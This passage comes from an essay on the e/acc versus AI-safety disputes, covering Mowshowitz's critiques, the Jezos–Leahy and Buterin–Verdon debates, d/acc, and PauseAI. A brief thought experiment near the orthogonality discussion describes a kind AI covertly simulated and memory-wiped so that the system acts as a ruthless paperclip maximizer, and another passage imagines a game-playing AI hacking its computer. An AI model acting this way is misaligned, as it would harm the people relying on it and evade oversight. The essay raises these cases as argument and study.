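The reply rebuts the charge that worried people hate technology, but not a stronger form of the nuclear comparison, which one of the readers who answered Grace set out in 2026. On this account, the campaign against nuclear power reduced the risk of another Chernobyl but made global warming much worse, and its supporters still won't accept that reactors are safe now. A campaign against AI could go the same way even if all its founders supported nuclear power, because founders don't get to decide where a movement stops. Mowshowitz's own views on nuclear power therefore don't answer this objection.

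His last objection was tactical. He suspected that people had chosen "e/acc vs. decel" because they thought nobody would ever pick "decel", and he warned that they would be unpleasantly surprised by how deeply unpopular even the more reasonable e/acc positions are outside Silicon Valley and one corner of Twitter. "The whole thing is almost designed to generate a backlash," he wrote. Accelerationists would have insulted their natural allies, the pro-technology libertarians, and would then face a public that had never much liked the tech industry.

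Americans have since turned out to be wary of AI, but it's hard to blame the labels for that. One participant in the 2026 discussion said that in every poll a plurality wanted more regulation. Another lived in a rural state where people were fighting over new data centers. Most of the protesters there had probably never heard the word "decel", and the participant reported that they talked about farmland, not an AI apocalypse.

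Mowshowitz is not gentle with his opponents either. In the same post that asks for civility, he describes the debate as a "cesspool of vitriol", calls e/acc "Lawful Stupid" and says Jezos's plan for the future is mind-blowingly stupid. Even the Waluigi comparison makes effective altruism the hero. One reader complained that he showed little curiosity about what Jezos thinks and spent much of his time on what Yudkowsky thinks Jezos thinks. Mowshowitz has since adopted his own label for people he opposes, "handoverism". It describes a position someone could accept or reject, while "decel" attributes to people a dislike of technology that they mostly don't have. But "Lawful Stupid" is just an insult, and he applied it to a label that, by his own account, mostly reasonable people were using.

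### What became of the labels

The writer Alexey Guzey predicted in 2023 that e/acc would be gone by the end of 2024. Mowshowitz was a little more cautious and expected people to have moved on to a different label within a year.

During Donald Trump's second term, Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* still treated e/acc as a threat that could turn into authoritarian government. In 2026 the documentary *The AI Doc* gave a good deal of time to AI optimists, and Grace thought Jezos had perhaps the most screen time of them.

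That was partly why she asked whether there were many e/accs at all. She had spoken to about three, each with unusual views. The movement seemed to her to combine the hope that a very powerful AI would destroy us with the belief that AI was unimpressive and therefore safe, both of which are on Mowshowitz's list. She suspected that e/acc barely existed and that other people kept it going. Journalists wanted somebody to put opposite the AI safety camp, trolls enjoyed playing the villain, and people upset by e/acc couldn't stop thinking about it. She guessed that the real opposition, which nobody makes documentaries about, was more like an OpenAI employee who has heard a bit about AI risk and finds it too annoying to think through.

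Mowshowitz is open to the same charge. He wrote his long post about Jezos partly as a reference in case Jezos kept coming up, and the post helped make Jezos the person people mention when they discuss e/acc.

Some of those who replied to Grace agreed that e/acc was finished. One said it had been a brief meme and that its large London meetups no longer took place. Another thought it had faded because members had nothing to do except post. Others thought she was looking for the wrong thing. One person who had taken inspiration from Jezos knew plenty of e/acc people on X who didn't always use the name. Another sorted the movement into camps much as Mowshowitz had, including one of believers in human replacement and one of defenders of open-source AI. They also used his "dial of progress" to explain why a third camp publicly demands acceleration at all costs while privately holding milder views.

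The ideas have also spread among people who never needed the label. One reader counted Marc Andreessen, the investor Garry Tan, the White House adviser David Sacks and Vice President JD Vance among those who see little risk in AI and want better medicine, economic growth and a stronger military sooner. Tan and Andreessen had promoted e/acc for a while. The reader thought none of the four shared Jezos's interest in moving beyond the human body.

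Parts of the old coalition now have narrower names. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls those people "AI successionists", a term that covers only one entry on Mowshowitz's list. Vitalik Buterin's "d/acc" is for people who want to speed up defensive and decentralized technology first, and its supporters also had a way to act on the idea. Listeners to his interview with 80,000 Hours could apply to a program that paid founders' living expenses for twelve weeks while they looked for a defensive technology to build a company around. In return, the program got an option to invest $250,000.

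The word "decel" is no longer tied to the argument about extinction. After tech executives who wanted faster AI backed Trump for president, 404 Media published an article titled *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

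## Did the fights show what the two sides disagree about?

In December 2023, while Jezos was looking for someone to debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly wondered what the two of them would argue about. As far as he could tell, they agreed on which actions would lead to which outcomes. On his reading, both expected a race to superintelligence to end with machines replacing humanity, which Yudkowsky thought was terrible and Jezos thought was good. Mowshowitz said he understood the disagreement the same way.

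If they were right, the argument was about values, and no discovery about AI could settle it. Yudkowsky described what would have given them something factual to discuss. Someone would have to predict that AIs built on almost any design will care about other conscious minds for their own sake, defend this as a truth about the world that others could check, and be willing to back off if it proved false. One reader of Mowshowitz's post answered that, with some caveats, this was "pretty much what I actually believe".

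### What does Jezos expect to happen?

Other readers thought Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz had misread Jezos. As proof, they quoted the 2022 tenets, in which Jezos and bayeslord wrote that conscious minds would outcompete unconscious "zombies". One reader called this a central crux, meaning a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. If Jezos believes what he wrote, he expects the future to be full of conscious life, whatever it is made of, while Yudkowsky does not.

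The critic who had passed on the phrase "transhumanist infighting" made the fullest case for this reading, calling e/acc an "alignment by default" philosophy. People who trust markets to guide technology won't expect AI to exterminate humanity, because that would destroy an enormous amount of value. According to the critic, Jezos had said he didn't expect it. Jezos would want AI to survive if an asteroid killed every human, or if people stopped having enough children, since some conscious life is better than none, but someone can hold that view without wanting AI to kill people.

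Liron Shapira, an opponent of e/acc who thinks doom is extremely likely, also remembers a factual dispute. He argued with Jezos, bayeslord and others in a Twitter audio room in September 2023 and later released the recording on his podcast, Doom Debates. In the episode notes (2025), he writes that e/accs think superintelligence "is unlikely to disempower humanity". He adds, mockingly, that they think so because a disaster would be an "illegal exception" to their rule that speeding up technology is always the best bet. He is describing a group whose members disagreed with one another, so his account is weaker evidence about Jezos himself.

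The tenets support part of each reading. Jezos and bayeslord make a prediction that Yudkowsky rejects, so the two sides disagree at least partly about outcomes. But Jezos and bayeslord also compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes around the earth, and they never promise that biological humans will survive. Mowshowitz goes further than the tenets when he writes that Jezos advocates actions he thinks "would probably kill everyone", though Mowshowitz said he was rather confident that Jezos would accept this description.

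Knowing whether the machines would be conscious would settle only part of the disagreement. If they weren't conscious, Jezos would have failed by his own standard. One reader thought the first human-level AI probably wouldn't be conscious, so anyone who wants to preserve "the light of consciousness" had a reason not to rush. If the machines were conscious, Mowshowitz would still object, because he wants people to survive. Another reader thought consciousness probably does give a mind an advantage, since it evolved as our abilities developed, but doubted that fun or happiness does. The winners of the competition might then be conscious but have lives that nobody would want.

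Some of the confusion was also about words. One reader would be happy to exist as an "upload", a human mind copied onto a computer. They noted that Jezos would call this posthuman, while others would call it transhuman, and guessed that some of the hatred came from this difference in terms. Mowshowitz wants "people surviving", which may or may not include uploads.

The reader who had accepted Yudkowsky's prediction named a different crux, the "orthogonality thesis". This is the idea that a mind can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, so that cleverness alone won't make an AI kind. The reader didn't believe it. Someone else replied with a thought experiment that begins by assuming that the thesis is false and every superintelligence cares about others:

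1. Put one of these caring AIs in a simulation without its knowledge.
2. Ask it, moment by moment, to predict what an imaginary AI that only wanted to make paperclips would do in a given situation.
3. Make the situation match the real world, carry out each predicted action there, and then wipe the AI's memory.

The whole system would behave like a ruthless paperclip maker even though the mind inside it was kind, so a dangerous superintelligence would be possible even if the orthogonality thesis were false. The remaining question is whether the training methods companies actually use will produce AIs that care about people. This is a better crux than consciousness because the answer matters to both sides and people can look for evidence.

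One reader complained that Mowshowitz had missed Jezos's view of consciousness despite spending a great deal of time on him. The reader blamed the tone of the debate, writing, "Polarization is the mind-killer." Mowshowitz had relied mostly on what Jezos said on Twitter, where his insults were easier to find than his views on consciousness.

### Three hours with Connor Leahy

It was hard to get Jezos to debate. He had wanted to appear on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, but when Patel offered to debate him, he refused and accused Patel of promoting worthless cryptocurrencies. He still declined when Patel offered to stream the conversation live without a moderator. He had also backed out of a debate with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He then agreed to debate Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, and traders on a prediction market put the chance of it happening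 at 83%.

The debate did happen, and Mowshowitz wrote it up in early 2024. The two men talked for about three hours, and the moderator stayed almost entirely out of it, which Mowshowitz thought made it very fair. The recording was titled *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, keeping the label "doomer" that Mowshowitz disliked. According to its list of topics, the debaters spent about half an hour near the start on whether any technology should be banned, including eight minutes on leaded gasoline. Leaded gasoline is an awkward case for e/acc because companies sold it for decades and governments had to ban it. The debaters then turned to a hypothetical method for causing "false vacuum collapse", in which space itself would fall into a lower-energy state and destroy everything in its path.

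Mowshowitz took extensive timestamped notes under the heading "Around the Debate in 80 Notes", because he wanted to get the arguments right and knew he would never go back and do it later. He admitted that at times his only interest in the debate was anthropological.

Mowshowitz concluded that there was more than one version of Jezos. "Actually Based Beff Jezos" was reasonable, asked excellent questions and "talks price", meaning that he accepted trade-offs and discussed how much of one thing to give up for another. Mowshowitz could imagine working with him. "Bold Based Beff Jezos" was civil but got carried away with physics metaphors and made sweeping claims that Mowshowitz thought false. "Caustic Based Beff Jezos" was abusive and appeared only on Twitter.

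His main complaint about the debate was that Jezos kept moving between the first two. Philosophers call this a "motte and bailey", in which a person makes the bold claim they want to make (the bailey) but defends a more modest one (the motte) when challenged. Jezos and Leahy both called it a "bait and switch". Mowshowitz heard Jezos say several times that he was only asking for something small, within a few minutes of asking for much more.

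The value of growth was one of the subjects on which his position shifted. At one point he clearly admitted that he valued things other than growth and free energy for their own sake. Few people would disagree with that, and it allows for giving up some growth for safety. But the movement's tenets make faster growth its whole aim. One reader replied that "cancer" is the usual word for "entities that are most inclined towards growth", a phrase that came up in connection with the debate.

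Another viewer heard a consistent position where Mowshowitz heard switching. In *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, the viewer, who belonged to neither camp but was somewhat closer to e/acc, discussed an exchange about government. Leahy argued that people need to make policy and improve institutions. Jezos replied that "we should do all that, I just think right now it's far too early". Leahy asked when the right time would be and how anyone would know. The viewer called Leahy's response one of the worst arguments in the debate, reasoning that people can keep checking how AI develops and slow down or stop if they need to.

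Leahy's question was better, because anyone who wants to wait for evidence should be able to describe it and will need enough time to act once it arrives. The viewer answered that if an AI trained to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft instead hacked the computer, by some strange manipulation of its bits, that would be a reason to slow down and work out what had happened. If Jezos accepted a test like this, he and Leahy would mainly disagree about timing, and Mowshowitz, who wanted governments to prepare for a pause, would be somewhere between them.

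Mowshowitz saw the same possibility. He thought all three of them had remarkably similar models of how the world works, with a few differences that changed the most important decisions. He wrote that the debate had raised questions worth whole books, that Jezos had put many of them to Leahy, and that many of Jezos's questions lacked good answers. This was a real concession, because he had written harshly about Jezos in December.

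Mowshowitz's division of Jezos into three characters is less convincing as an explanation. He admitted that he wasn't always sure which one was speaking, and nobody can know which one is real. Giving the good arguments to one character and the bad ones to another also made it hard to credit Jezos with a single view that has strong and weak parts. Someone who talks for three hours without notes will put things more strongly at some moments than at others.

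### The accusation of violence

Jezos and Leahy both said it had been a good discussion, and Jezos invited Yudkowsky to debate him too. But Jezos also said Leahy was grandstanding, went back to posting memes and accused Leahy of having called for violence.

Jezos based his accusation on a passage in which Leahy said that society has to limit competition. Mowshowitz thought Leahy was describing the ordinary idea that the state has a monopoly on force: people agree not to attack one another, and the police enforce this, so people can settle disputes with words. Mowshowitz saw no threat in the passage and no encouragement of violence. He thought the accusation was either deliberate nonsense or a sign of "extreme and unhealthy paranoia".

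Mowshowitz did think Leahy had made a mistake by bringing up force, which was unnecessary and gave Jezos an opening. During the debate, Jezos responded exactly as Mowshowitz thought he should, by pointing out that the remark was unwise without seeming alarmed. Since Jezos had reacted calmly at the time, his later accusation probably had more to do with his Twitter audience than with anything Leahy said.

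Mowshowitz remained willing to discuss the questions from the debate. He was glad he had covered a debate in this way once, but said, "I see no need to ever do it again".

Some of his readers were more worried about their own side. One saw a "culture-war-like tribal conflict" beginning to affect people concerned about AI safety, and feared what it would do to their judgment and to future policy. The reader suggested that they publicly correct an ally's bad argument whenever they would have corrected the same mistake by an opponent. Another reader replied that only calm and polished people should speak for the cause, citing the film *Don't Look Up*, in which a scientist loses her temper on television while warning about a comet. Someone then applied the suggested policy to this reply, objecting that a film isn't evidence and giving the comment a weak downvote.

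They also disagreed about Leahy's manner. One reader disliked his combative public persona, doubted it would help, and pointed out that others in the field were consistently friendly and thoughtful. The reader also thought that minor problems with Yudkowsky's personality in the 2000s were why a dozen or so people still spent far too much of their time hating him.

### Buterin tries a different question

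Vitalik Buterin had already found a way of arguing that annoyed people less. He published *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) in the week after the OpenAI board fight, as a reply to Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed that technology could make the future vastly better, but wrote that its direction matters as well as its speed. He argued that some technologies improve the world more reliably than others, and that some reduce the harm others do, as a vaccine might protect people against an engineered virus. He didn't think profit-seeking companies would automatically choose the right ones.

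Buterin illustrated three views of technology with pictures of a path. In the anti-technology view, safety lies behind us and dystopia ahead. In the accelerationist view, danger lies behind us and utopia ahead. In his own view, danger lies behind us and several paths lie ahead, some good and some bad. He calls the program that follows from this view d/acc, for defensive or decentralized acceleration.

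Mowshowitz welcomed the essay partly because Buterin was "a credible messenger" and many people had embraced it. The interviewer at 80,000 Hours thought the essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever shared approvingly. The acknowledgments help explain this reception, since Buterin thanked Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's institute for his comments, and also Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm.

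People can share an essay without accepting all of it, however. An enthusiast could like Buterin's hopes for technology and ignore his remark about profit, which conflicts with Andreessen's trust in markets. A worried reader could like his warnings about AI and pay little attention to the rest. Buterin gave both sides something to discuss, but they would still have to agree on which technologies are defensive and what to do about the others.

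In December 2023 Mowshowitz suggested Buterin as a possible moderator for a debate with Jezos, but Buterin eventually became the opponent. He met Jezos, who was now using his real name, Verdon, on a podcast from Andreessen's firm. The firm released the episode on March 25 as a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) and again on April 9 as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The host, Eddy Lazzarin, was not neutral on the subject, having also recorded an episode for a16z called "The Case Against an AI Pause".

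The conversation lasted 98 minutes, about half as long as the one with Leahy. In a16z crypto's chapter list, "The core disagreement" takes up four minutes and "Should AI be slowed down?" about eight. Open-source software and hardware take up 18 minutes, and using cryptocurrency technology to build trust between humans and AI takes up more than 14. Buterin and Verdon both dislike concentrated power, so they had much to discuss besides their disagreement about speed.

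Buterin did put numbers on that disagreement. Coinlive reports that he wasn't opposed to AGI but thought it would be safer if it arrived in eight years than in four. He thought a four-year delay would be worth it but a four-hundred-year delay would be unacceptable. This is what Mowshowitz meant by "talking price". Buterin would accept a far longer delay than the three months in Mowshowitz's own thought experiment, and anyone who disagrees can say how long a delay they would accept and what they would expect to gain from it.

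But Buterin also doubted that humanity can choose the eight-year path. This brings him closer to Verdon, who had argued since 2022 that planners can't steer a chaotic system. If they are both right, their preferred dates matter much less, and the useful question is whether governments and companies could slow AI down if they wanted to. The debate didn't settle that question, but people can investigate it by looking at chip supply, inspections and treaties. Someone could also change sides on it without changing their mind about the value of human beings.

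### Between the camps

After listening to Leahy and Jezos, Mowshowitz wrote that he was much closer to the reasonable Jezos than to mainstream opinion on several questions, though Jezos took those positions further than he would. He considered Leahy's position consistent but relatively extreme.

Buterin also disagrees with some others in the middle. In December 2026 he argued against a plan, discussed by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a supposedly safe company would try to gain a decisive lead over its rivals. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he wanted open access to models, defenses spread across many groups, cryptographic checks and international oversight, so that safety wouldn't depend on one laboratory.

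Mowshowitz sees danger both in a "unipolar" world, in which one group controls the most powerful AI, and in a "multipolar" one, in which many do. He weighed the two in an August 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution titled *Pick Your Poison*. Spreading AI widely protects people against a tyrant, but it does less to address his fear that competition among many powerful AIs would leave humans with nothing. He also argued that the leading companies need to pace their development, which d/acc alone wouldn't make them do.

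Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, criticizes him from the other direction. In an interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she accused respected people in AI safety of "selling out" the cause, including Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky, effective altruists, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Shapira himself. Yudkowsky is even more pessimistic than Mowshowitz, so she can't have picked her targets for thinking the danger is small.

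Someone who wants a pause now could object to much in Mowshowitz's position. He declined to join the campaign in 2024, and by 2026 he would support a global pause only under certain conditions. If Elmore is right about how little time is left, waiting for those conditions could be fatal. Mowshowitz could reply that governments are more likely to listen to someone who clearly likes technology and says in advance what would justify a pause.

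Shapira wondered whether her approach would drive away the movement's allies for little benefit, or whether AI safety needed someone willing to say such things. He also objected when she psychoanalyzed the people she criticized. Mowshowitz had treated Cowen and Andreessen similarly in 2023.
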